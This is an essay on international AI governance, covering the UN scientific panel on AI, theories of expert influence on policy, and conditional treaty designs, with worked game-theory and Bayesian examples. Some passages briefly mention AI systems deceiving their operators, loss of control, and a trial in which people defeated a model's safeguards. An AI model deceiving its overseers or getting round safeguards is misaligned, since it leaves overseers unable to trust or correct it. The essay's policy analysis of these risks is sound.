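For many countries, the main benefit could be knowledge that does not come from a company or a foreign ministry. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the panel's finding that most governments, including those of some advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also reports that developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and that translation errors can affect medical diagnoses and treatment. A health ministry with no AI laboratory could use this finding to demand tests in its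 own languages before buying a system. At the UN, delegates from such countries would probably make more specific demands, and sometimes take positions that suit neither Washington nor Beijing. Their knowledge would still be only partly independent, because the panel relies on what developers disclose. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's description of the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic".

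An assessment may matter even if it changes nobody's mind, because officials who are already worried can cite it against their colleagues. A digital minister who wants mandatory testing can make a stronger case to an economics ministry worried about competitiveness with a report by 40 experts than with a personal opinion. Haas recognised that politicians often seek expert advice to justify what they already want, and that they can blame the experts if things go wrong. He added that these experts sometimes move a policy towards goals the politicians had not intended. Evidence of this effect would be cabinet papers and budgets showing that a ministry had been losing an argument, cited the assessment and then won. A citation alone would prove little, since the ministry might have won without it. Outsiders might wait years to see such documents.

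Assessments also give experts from rival states a reason to keep meeting. Chatham House argues that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty, which makes some conversations easier. In March 2024, Western and Chinese AI scientists met in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for the technology and called for global cooperation. Such contact would be working if meetings continued while diplomats were not speaking, and advisers in both capitals began to recommend the same tests or warn of the same failures. Supporters would most like to repeat the precedent in Adler (1992). *The emergence of cooperation* argues that American arms control experts played a key part in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control, which led, in Cross's summary, to the regime under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

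### What experts can agree on when they disagree about the danger

This view assumes that experts can agree among themselves. Bommasani notes that some expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. Estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website. Such disagreement is a serious problem for Haas's theory in particular, because he observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political rather than technical grounds. Cross hypothesises that more cohesive expert communities have more influence, but the UN chose its panel for variety.

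Experts may not need to agree on much, however. Adler found that the American arms control community was really several factions with enough common ground to oppose their shared rivals. Bommasani notes that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before years of work produced a consensus. He also points out that AI experts who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to investigate it. Both camps would benefit from better measurements. The Singapore paper likewise recommends that policymakers require frontier developers to report more of the evidence that researchers need.

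Experts have also begun to agree on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If 10 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 13 in 100 could do so with a model's help, the marginal risk is the extra three in 100. People could accept that result whether or not they expect a catastrophe. Bommasani cites the International AI Safety Report's finding of a high-level consensus that experts should judge the risks of open models this way.

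The concept works less well in other cases, partly because the answer depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, each may add a little danger while the total keeps growing. The concept also suits misuse better than loss of control, because there is no existing rate of people losing control of highly capable AI systems to compare a new system against.

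Experts could also state in advance what would change their minds. Bommasani suggests "if-then" protocols, in which people agree beforehand what should follow from a given finding. A researcher who doubts that AI systems will deceive their operators could name a test result that would count against this view, and a more worried colleague could name one that would be reassuring. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that evidence of deceptive AI behaviour is growing. Without prior agreement on what would count, sceptics can accept all of this evidence and still think it matters little.

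This reply answers the claim that consensus is impossible, but the agreement it promises is mostly about procedures. Knowing that experts agree on how to study a model does little to help a government that must decide this year whether to restrict it. Consensus is also hardest to reach on the dangers that worry some governments most. Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that the climate panel's search for agreement favoured expected outcomes with numerical estimates and may have led it to play down extreme possibilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling feared that developers' commercial and geopolitical interests would push an AI panel in the same direction. Governments might then take reassurance from a cautiously worded report about a danger on which the experts had only failed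 to agree.

Even a firm consensus would have to persuade governments that expect to lose by accepting it. Haas acknowledged that earlier research on expert consensus had not explained how a reluctant state comes to accept findings that conflict with its perceived interests. His theory is most convincing where officials have few settled views, as they did on trade in services. On AI, American officials already have firm views about what they would lose under global rules, as Chinese officials do about what they would lose without them.

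## The view that politics decides how evidence is used

Sceptics doubt that shared evidence will bring governments together, because they think governments usually decide what they want before they turn to the evidence. In their view, governments settle conflicts over values and interests politically, if at all, and until then each side finds research to support its position. This can happen without anyone lying or any of the studies being wrong.

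### Why more research can deepen a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), drew this argument mainly from American environmental disputes. He accepted that science produces verifiable facts about nature, but he saw a problem in how many it produces, which he called an "excess of objectivity". Climate change can be a problem of energy, farming, public health or economic development, and each description has its own experts and sound research. Nobody can combine all of this into one complete picture, so everyone who uses facts about a complex problem has to select some of them.

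In 2004, people who wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions could cite climate models suggesting that warming might make extreme weather worse. Their opponents could cite research on natural hazards, which attributed rising losses from extreme weather to economic growth and more people living in exposed places. Both groups relied on respectable work, so discarding bad studies would not have ended the argument.

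Sarewitz then argued that scientific disciplines have their own values. In 2001 Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the engineered crop. Geneticists who modified individual plants attacked the study's methods, and one of them called it worthless. An ecologist who studied how genes spread agreed that half of the paper was weak but thought the other half was well supported. Sarewitz thought industry money could not fully explain the quarrel. The geneticists wanted to control the traits of a particular plant, while the ecologists worried about how that plant might affect everything around it.

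Finally, Sarewitz argued that uncertainty tends to grow as the political stakes rise. Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the proposed site for America's most dangerous nuclear waste, and its safety depended partly on how much water seeped through the rock. For more than a decade, research sponsored by the Department of Energy, which ran the project, put the rate at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Under pressure from critics, the department dug a tunnel and found water containing traces of nuclear weapons tests, so the water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated a rate of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results. In 2002 the government went ahead anyway because, he argued, the Republicans had consolidated power and favoured the project.

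Research can improve a decision even when it doesn't produce agreement. The tunnel made the dispute worse, but it also showed that one range was too narrow, which is useful to know before burying nuclear waste.

Sarewitz concluded that politicians should argue openly about values and goals first, then ask scientists to help reach those goals. His model was the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Machines had failed to register a valid vote on more than 175,000 ballots, and an unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging those ballots. The Supreme Court ended the contest after 36 days, and most Americans accepted the new president without agreeing on the true count. This model suits AI less well than it suits a domestic dispute, because rival governments have no court whose ruling they would all accept.

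### Scientific and political authority

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology in society, doubts that anyone can separate the two stages neatly. Her *States of Knowledge* (2004) uses the term "co-production" for the idea that how people understand the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it. Scientific knowledge depends on institutions, instruments and conventions, and societies in turn organise themselves around what they think they know.

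The threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI training is a plausible example. The number of operations is a real property of a model's training, but regulators also use it to decide which developers are accountable to them. Once companies start reporting their models by this measure, researchers have more data about models above the threshold, and the threshold begins to look like a natural boundary.

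The UN panel's authority may work in the same way. A government that accepts the panel as a judge of AI's dangers also concedes, to some extent, that those dangers are the UN's business. This would help explain why the United States opposed appointing the panel's members before they had produced any findings.

### When science can settle a choice

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, tried to identify the cases in which evidence does decide policy. In *When Scientists Politicize Science*, Pielke (2006) criticised the linear model, the belief that people must first get the science right and that the right policy will then follow. He drew on the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. On forests, Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science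 but agreed on sensible policies. On climate, they largely agreed on the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that required rich countries to cut emissions. This is only one dispute, but it shows that people can agree on policy without agreeing on the facts, and can agree on the facts without agreeing on policy.

In *Values*, a chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) imagines fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so they need to know where it is and how fast it is moving, and a good answer will largely settle what they should do. The same people then have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community, and no amount of new information will bring the two sides together. On this account, science is most useful where people share values and uncertainty is low. *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book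 in The New Atlantis, adds the condition that there are only a few options to choose from.

Some questions about AI resemble Pielke's tornado example. The American and Chinese governments both want to keep terrorists from getting a model's help with a weapon, and testers can check whether a particular safeguard blocks such requests. Whether a country should depend on foreign models is much more like his abortion example. Loss of control falls in between. No government wants it, but experts are very unsure how likely it is, so only one of Pielke's conditions holds. Better evidence could matter more on this question than general scepticism about science's influence on policy would suggest, though perhaps not soon.

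Pielke also thought that scientists could change a dispute by creating new options. While some scientists argued over whether to regulate chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, others invented substitutes, which later helped persuade industry to accept regulation. A cheap way to check what a rival's AI developers are doing might have a similar effect, but an assessment body can't produce one by reviewing the literature.

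### One finding, two policies

Opposed groups can read the same report as support for what they already want. In one of Sarewitz's cases, oceanographers planned to measure global warming by sending sound over long distances through the sea, and biologists feared the sound would harm whales. A US National Research Council study could neither confirm nor rule out harm to marine mammals. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, and the biologists thought it justified their opposition.

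At the launch of the UN panel's report, Maria Ressa said that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed. Here too, two governments could fully accept the statement, expect it to hold for more capable systems as well, and still reach opposite policies, in the ways the table sets out.

| | Government that chooses restraint | Government that chooses faster national development |
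|---|---|---|
| Shared finding | Nobody can guarantee that more capable AI systems will do as instructed | Nobody can guarantee that more capable AI systems will do as instructed |
| Belief about the danger | A failure anywhere could harm us, perhaps irreversibly | Without our own systems, we would have to rely on foreign ones that we cannot inspect |
| Belief about rivals | If we accept limits, they probably will too | They will keep building whatever we do |
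| Preference | We would rather lose some of the benefits than run this risk | We would rather run the risk with systems we control than with someone else's |
| Conclusion | Seek limits on more capable systems | Build our own as fast as possible |

Both governments have understood the science. The finding strengthens both of their arguments, because the systems' unreliability is a reason to stop building them and a reason not to depend on a foreign company's version. If the panel confirmed the finding with more certainty next year, each government could become more confident in its own policy.

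A hypothetical calculation shows why even an alarming assessment might not persuade the second government to hold back. Its officials put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent if only their rival builds the systems and at 12 per cent if both countries do, so holding back alone reduces the risk by two percentage points. A new report persuades them to double both figures. Holding back alone would then reduce the risk by four points, which may still seem too little to justify becoming dependent. If they expected their rival to stop as well, holding back would reduce the risk from 24 per cent to almost nothing. Their decision depends mostly on what they expect the rival to do, and AI researchers know little about that.

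The argument for faster development has a weak point that assessors could examine. A national AI system would be no more certain to obey than a foreign one, so the government has to assume that its control over the developer makes up for this. Experts could study whether it does, or whether the right to test foreign models would protect the country just as well, but they could not tell the government how much to value independence.

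No government has publicly set out either argument in full. The argument for restraint resembles the French foreign minister's view that AI should advance no faster than people's ability to control it. The argument for national development combines the American refusal to slow down with the fear of dependence that Chinese and Russian officials express.

### Whose questions the experts assess

Someone also has to choose what an assessment will cover. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke notes that governments help define the questions for the climate and biodiversity panels. The founders of the AI panel wanted its experts to control the content of their reports. That protects them from political pressure, but it also lets a government accept every finding and still complain that the experts studied the wrong thing.

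The American charge of overreach makes most sense as a complaint about the panel's choice of topics. The panel cannot regulate anything, but every year it will ask about the harm AI may do as well as the good, and the United States will face the most scrutiny because it has most of the leading developers. The American concern about authoritarian influence can be read the same way. Officials might fear, for example, that the experts would write at length about corporate monopoly and very little about state surveillance.

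Developing countries want different questions on the agenda. When the United Nations General Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay's delegate asked on behalf of the G77 for rules that guarantee poorer countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel's working methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In the UN's account of the meeting, no delegate complained that catastrophic risk was displacing access and development, but Pouget and colleagues had expected such frustration if an assessment covered only the dangers of advanced AI. The complaint would be reasonable even if those dangers were real. The more time the panel's 40 experts spend on loss of control, the less they have for problems such as medical software that fails in a country's own languages, which a health minister may need answers about first.

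A fairer choice of topics would solve only part of the problem, because the panel reviews existing research. Companies fund much of that research, and Oweke points out that this skews it towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. The experts could put a developing country's question at the top of their list and find that hardly anyone had studied it.

### How far evidence can narrow the choice

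Jasanoff (2008) gives the best reply to the sceptics in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book for American Scientist. She objects that the line between tornado questions, which evidence can help settle, and abortion questions, which turn on values, moves as people learn more. Climate knowledge, for instance, has made some carbon-intensive habits look less like private choices and more like harm to others.

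She also thought experts sometimes help most by reducing the number of options. In 1984 the Warnock Commission recommended that British scientists be allowed to experiment on human embryos under state regulation, but only until the fourteenth day. People who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo could accept that limit. It did not follow from biology alone, but it would have been much harder to defend without any biological basis.

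AI experts could similarly narrow the debate by ruling out the claim that developers have solved the problem of control. A government could still argue for restraint, compulsory testing or faster national development, but it would have to admit the risk it was taking.

Some factual disputes also end, including several that Sarewitz used as examples. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95 per cent probability that an earthquake would strike one stretch of California's San Andreas fault by 1993, but none did. The Mexican government confirmed that engineered genes had spread into local maize. In 2004 Sarewitz listed the extent to which greenhouse gases cause warming as a point of disagreement among climate scientists, and that disagreement has largely ended. The political conflicts often outlasted the factual ones, as he would expect, but officials had fewer factual claims to use as cover for their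 political positions.

Some evidence suggests that disputes about AI depend less on values than the sceptical view implies. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Later evidence could in principle settle these questions.

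But podcast guests do not have to protect a country's industry or armed forces, so this result is weak evidence about governments. The speakers also left more than 40 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the software had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues add that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence.

### What would count against the sceptics

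Almost everyone, including Haas, accepts that evidence alone does not determine policy. The stronger sceptical claim is that governments' positions follow their values and interests whatever the assessors find, and that research on a high-stakes dispute tends to widen it. The historical record could contradict this stronger claim.

The clearest counterexample would be a government that gave up a convenient claim after an assessment, even though its leaders had not changed and the remedy had not become cheaper. Sarewitz did not think ozone qualified. The problem had one main chemical cause, diplomats were receptive to cuts before scientists had answered the major questions, and the chemical company DuPont had developed alternatives. The political scientist Karen Litfin also doubts that scientific agreement alone produced the ozone treaty. A case with a costly remedy and powerful opponents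 would be a stronger counterexample.

The sceptics' case would also be weaker if estimates converged over successive assessments while the stakes rose and critics from rival countries joined the work. The opposite happened at Yucca Mountain. A finding that moved two opposed governments towards the same policy would also count against the sceptics, especially if one government had to give up an advantage.

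A determined sceptic can explain away almost any such case by finding a hidden interest afterwards. A fair test would require observers to record each government's interests and expected position before the assessment appears. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. If the Trump administration then accepted binding limits on American developers and cited the panel's findings as its reason, without a Chinese concession or a domestic accident to explain the change, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical view.

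## The view that governments can agree without sharing premises

Even if the sceptics are right that assessments rarely change what governments want, governments with incompatible premises might still agree. A treaty commits its parties to certain actions and can leave each to decide why. Governments can accept the same measure for different reasons, or they can promise now to act later if some event shows that the danger is real. Scientists do not have to persuade anyone beforehand in either case, though a promise to act later would give them a good deal of other work.

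### One measure, several reasons

Judges often agree on a ruling without agreeing on the theory behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that courts could hardly work otherwise, because judges who disagree about liberty and equality have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. They agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without settling the deeper question, which Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. Similarly, people can pass a law protecting endangered species without agreeing on why the species should be protected. Some may feel a duty to nature, others may think the species keep an ecosystem stable, and others may think an obscure plant could one day yield a medicine.

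Agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite way, when people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. Sunstein observed that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by settling on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what they require. He was more interested in agreement on particular results. His later article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), described how people who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more specific.

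Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They were writing about researchers who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others who worried about much more capable future systems. They recommended incompletely theorized agreements where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem cannot wait. For example, both camps could support more caution in publishing AI research, one because criminals might exploit it now and the other because of what advanced systems might do later.

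A judge has to decide the case, but a government that dislikes every available measure can carry on as before. To win agreement, a measure therefore has to serve each government's own aims. Protecting a model's trained parameters from theft might appeal to American officials who fear losing their lead and to European officials who fear criminals. Chinese officials could also want to keep models from terrorists, but still object that better security would entrench the American lead.

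The most ambitious use of this approach is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues propose the halt because of misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. But they point out that it would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between rivals, so people who dismiss misalignment could support it.

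Even governments determined to stay ahead may have reasons for restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it is a mistake to race to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI is feasible soon and would let its owner dominate other countries. But they argue that haste makes loss of control more likely, and that a rival that fears domination might start a war to prevent it.

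Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends heavily on what the rival does. In one of their payoff tables, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 for racing too and 0 for holding back. Racing is never the worse choice in this table, so a government would need some further reason to hold back. The reason they give is that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race.

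### Conditional commitments

Negotiation analysts such as Howard Raiffa, David Lax and James Sebenius argue that differing forecasts can help parties reach a deal. For example, the seller of a company may expect high profits that the buyer doubts. If part of the price depends on future profits, the seller expects to receive that part and the buyer expects not to pay it, so both can accept the deal. Governments could similarly make conditional commitments on AI, which would bind them only if an agreed trigger occurred.

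Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a duty to restrain their AI developers. The duty would cost each state 10 and give each protection worth 30 if the danger is real. A thinks the chance that it is real is 10 per cent, and B thinks it is 60 per cent.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | 0.1 × 30 − 10 = −7 | 0.6 × 30 − 10 = +8 |
| Duty that binds only if a trigger shows the danger is real | 0.1 × (30 − 10) = +2 | 0.6 × (30 − 10) = +12 |

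A refuses the unconditional duty. B could try to persuade A that the danger is more likely, but A's estimate would have to rise above one third for the duty to be worth its cost. B could also pay A between 7 and 8 to sign, but the two states together would be only 1 better off. The conditional duty leaves them 14 better off without A having to change its mind, because nobody pays the 10 if the danger turns out not to exist.

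Real triggers will sometimes come too late. Let the trigger work in time with probability *q*, and assume that when it is late both states still pay the 10 but get no protection. The conditional duty is then worth 0.1 × (30*q* − 10) to A and 0.6 × (30*q* − 10) to B. Both values are positive if *q* is above one third, so A will accept quite an unreliable trigger. B prefers the conditional duty to the unconditional one only if its value exceeds 8, which requires *q* to be above about 0.78. (If a late trigger cost nothing, A would accept any chance of success at all, and B's figure would fall to two thirds.)

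When *q* is between one third and 0.78, B prefers the unconditional duty, but A will not sign it, so the conditional duty is the best agreement B can get. B may still hold out in the hope that the next assessment will alarm A. If it doesn't, both states will have gone without protection in the meantime.

False alarms matter more to A than to B. If the trigger catches every real danger in time but also goes off in a fraction *f* of the cases where there is none, the duty is worth 2 − 9*f* to A, which will refuse if *f* is above about 22 per cent. The duty's value to B falls only to 12 − 4*f*, so B would accept frequent false alarms. A, the sceptical state, would therefore press for a trigger that seldom goes off by mistake, while B, the worried state, would press for one that goes off early. Because A gains at most 2 from the duty, it also has no reason to sign if inspections cost each state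 more than that, whatever they find.

The two states need not agree about the danger even after the alarm. If the trigger always catches a real danger and has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, an alarm would raise A's estimate from 10 to about 53 per cent and B's from 60 to about 94 per cent. Both estimates would be above one third, so both states would have reason to carry out the duty. This holds only if A trusts the stated error rate.

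The example also assumes that both states lose equally from restraint. If A led the world in AI and valued its lead at more than 30, it would not sign even with a perfect trigger. Conditional commitments help when governments disagree about how likely a danger is, but they help much less when a government would rather run the risk than give up its position.

### Proposals for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and proposes its own conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would test these models during development, auditors would inspect the developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. If the institutes found that a model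 posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its developer paused work on it.

Only the pause is conditional. The audits and reports would bind from the start, so a sceptical government would have to pay for them before anyone had found a danger. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would reduce how much governments need to agree on beforehand, but they concede that reaching an agreement may require a shift in how the public and policymakers perceive the risk. They want companies to report harmful incidents, partly to build support.

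In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have already capped the computing power that developers may use to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap. Finke judges possible conditions mainly by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell whether they have been met, and how much freedom they leave governments. An expiry date, for example, is easy to check but unrelated to the danger. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but people may dispute whether there has been enough of it.

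Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the phase, they could extend it by two years or end the agreement. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre has taken so far. The paper assumes that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It therefore shows how worried governments might manage an agreement, but does not explain how a sceptical government might come to sign one.

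| Proposal | Duties from the start | What would change them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Testing, audits and reporting | A finding of unacceptable risk, which leads to a pause | AI safety institutes |
| Finke | A cap on training | Conditions specified during the first five years | A new organisation proposes, governments accept |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, and limits on some research | Among other things, years of success in solving alignment problems | A council led at first by the United States and China |

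These designs place the burden of proof differently. Under the conditional treaty, restraint begins when testers find an unacceptable risk. Under the other two, restraint continues until governments accept that relaxing it is safe. When the evidence is ambiguous, developers can therefore carry on under the conditional treaty but must wait under the other designs. State A would want the conditional treaty and State B would probably want one of the others, so they cannot settle the choice with scientific evidence.

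### What a trigger requires of assessors

An assessment body that supported conditional commitments would spend less effort describing how serious AI risk is and more defining what would count as a sign of it. It would have to define the event that triggers a commitment precisely enough for rival governments to recognise it, which nobody has yet done publicly for the US–Chinese incident channel. Somebody would then have to take the measurements and certify that the event had occurred.

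The UN panel could do part of this within its present mandate. For each possible trigger, it could report how often the test misses a real danger, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much time a positive result would leave. Governments would then choose among them. If the panel recommended one, it would be siding with A or B, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to be non-prescriptive. The measurements would have to come from bodies with access to the models, such as the AI safety institutes. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent, since seismologists studied how to detect underground explosions before governments agreed to ban them.

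The science cannot yet support the most demanding version of this role. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The proposals they review set computing thresholds for oversight from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

However, a trigger requires only good evidence of one specified danger, which may be easier to obtain than a certificate of safety. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions doesn't show that it can help a novice make a weapon. He suggests starting with a result that would convince policymakers, such as one from a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon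 with a model's help, and working backwards to a practical test. Cheap tests could then identify which models need closer study, and governments could impose the costly duty only after the more convincing result.

Finke similarly doubts that governments should ask an expert council for the overall probability of a catastrophe. Governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious than its members. The council might do better with specific technical problems that governments name in advance. Governments would in effect be applying Bommasani's "if-then" protocols to their own policies.

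### Late and manipulated triggers

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning before pausing, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities and governments need to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be far more intrusive. By then, chips would also have spread, and some states might have built secret facilities. In the worked example, all of this lowers *q*. If *q* falls below one third, the conditional duty has negative value for either state.

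Governments could set the trigger earlier, though this would cause more false alarms. That would suit B better than A, but lighter duties could make it tolerable to both. A weak warning might require only more testing and better security, and a strong one a pause. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their halt that begins with transparency and confidence-building, though they see the stages as steps toward restrictions they already consider necessary.

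Early triggers would also need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could stay below a fixed threshold and, after three years, train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computation. One treaty proposal has its parties review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Diplomats would struggle to renegotiate that often, so they would probably have to delegate the revisions to experts.

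A defined trigger also gives people something to manipulate. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose. An opponent of relaxing the rules could deliberately cause AI incidents to keep the condition from being met. A test can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

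Inspectors can make manipulation harder if they have access to a model's inner workings and can visit sites where they suspect a violation, as Scholefield and colleagues propose. Inspectors could also keep the exact tests secret and change them often. But a government that cannot see a test may not trust the result, especially if a rival's experts designed the test.

### Disputes over the certifier

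Scholefield and colleagues would require a pause when a risk is "unacceptable". The word plays much the same role as "reasonable" in Sunstein's account of regulatory agencies. Governments could all sign because the hardest question, which risks are acceptable, would be left to the institutes, and the dispute would then move there.

National institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. An American institute would then judge American models, and the other parties would have to accept its results. A government that expected a result it disliked could weaken its institute or delay the finding. An international certifier would be less open to such pressure, but the United States already objects to a UN panel whose findings are not binding. It would presumably object more strongly to a certifier whose findings could stop an American company's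 work.

Defenders of conditional commitments can reply that a dispute over a certifier is at least more specific than one about the future of AI. Governments can bargain over who appoints the experts, which tests they use and how many must agree. If they settle these rules before a crisis, they won't know which model the first finding will concern, though American officials know it is likely to be an American one.

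Governments could also keep the final decision, as they would in Finke's proposal. That would make it easier for them to join but would weaken the commitment, because a government that can reject the finding has promised little more than to consider it. In the worked example, B agrees to the deal in return for confidence that A will act when the trigger is met, so letting A reject the finding would remove much of what B gains.

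### Whether shallow agreements last

Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle, because people who have never discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. They regard such agreements as a stopgap. A quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. They advise negotiators to agree on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests, because a promise of "responsible" development can hide the disagreement without producing action.

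A halt that governments supported for different reasons would come under strain when one of them wanted to end it. A government that joined to protect jobs might be satisfied once it had retrained its workers, while one that feared loss of control would want to wait for a solution to alignment. Finke recognises that an accurate condition for relaxing the limits requires the parties to agree on why they adopted them. Governments that avoided that discussion when they signed would have to hold it later. None of the nine arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined specifies when it would have served its purpose and should end, so there is little precedent for settling the question in advance.

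The record of those treaties is mixed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used the clause in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states, but by then the treaty had lasted 30 years. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal. In both cases the withdrawing state judged for itself whether the events were extraordinary. A trigger that an independent body had to certify would be harder to abuse, though no certifier could force a great power to stay in a treaty.

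Some arrangements would fail without shared beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage or attack any project that comes close to superintelligence. Such deterrence could keep the peace only if each government already believed that its rivals considered such a project intolerable. A government that was unaware of this, or did not believe it, could start a war by accident.

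Conditional commitments require fewer shared premises, but they still require some. A signed because it expected never to have to carry out the duty, and if a test result triggers the duty, A can save 10 by calling the test faulty. A has a reason of its own to comply only if the result raises its estimate of the probability of danger above one third. The two governments can therefore disagree about how likely the danger is, but they must agree on what would count as evidence of it.

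## Whether the same evidence brings opposed beliefs together

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much agreement between governments depends on whether they read the evidence in the same way. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

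new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of seeing it if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. If a test gives an alarming result for half of all dangerous models and one in ten harmless ones, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of five.

### How a shared finding can widen the gap

Suppose a sceptical government puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and a worried government puts it at 20 per cent. Testers then report that a model deceived its operators in an experiment, and both governments consider this result five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptical government's odds rise from 1/99 to 5/99, a probability of about 4.8 per cent. The worried government's odds rise from 1/4 to 5/4, or about 56 per cent.

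Both governments have read the finding in the same way and revised their estimates correctly, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 to 51 percentage points. The worried government's odds are still 24.75 times the sceptical government's, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. More findings of the same strength would eventually bring the two estimates together, provided each was independent of the others.

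| Findings so far | Sceptical government | Worried government | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 55.6% | 50.7 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 86.2% | 66.0 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 96.9% | 41.1 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 99.4% | 13.0 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.9% | 2.9 |

Shared evidence can even start a dispute over policy. In the example of States A and B, restraint was worthwhile for a state that put the danger above one third. By that standard, neither of these governments would want restraint at first. After one finding, the worried government would want it and the sceptical one would not. Both would want restraint only after the third finding. Sarewitz's observation that research can deepen a controversy therefore holds even when nobody selects facts or misreads them, though in this example the controversy ends if good evidence keeps arriving.

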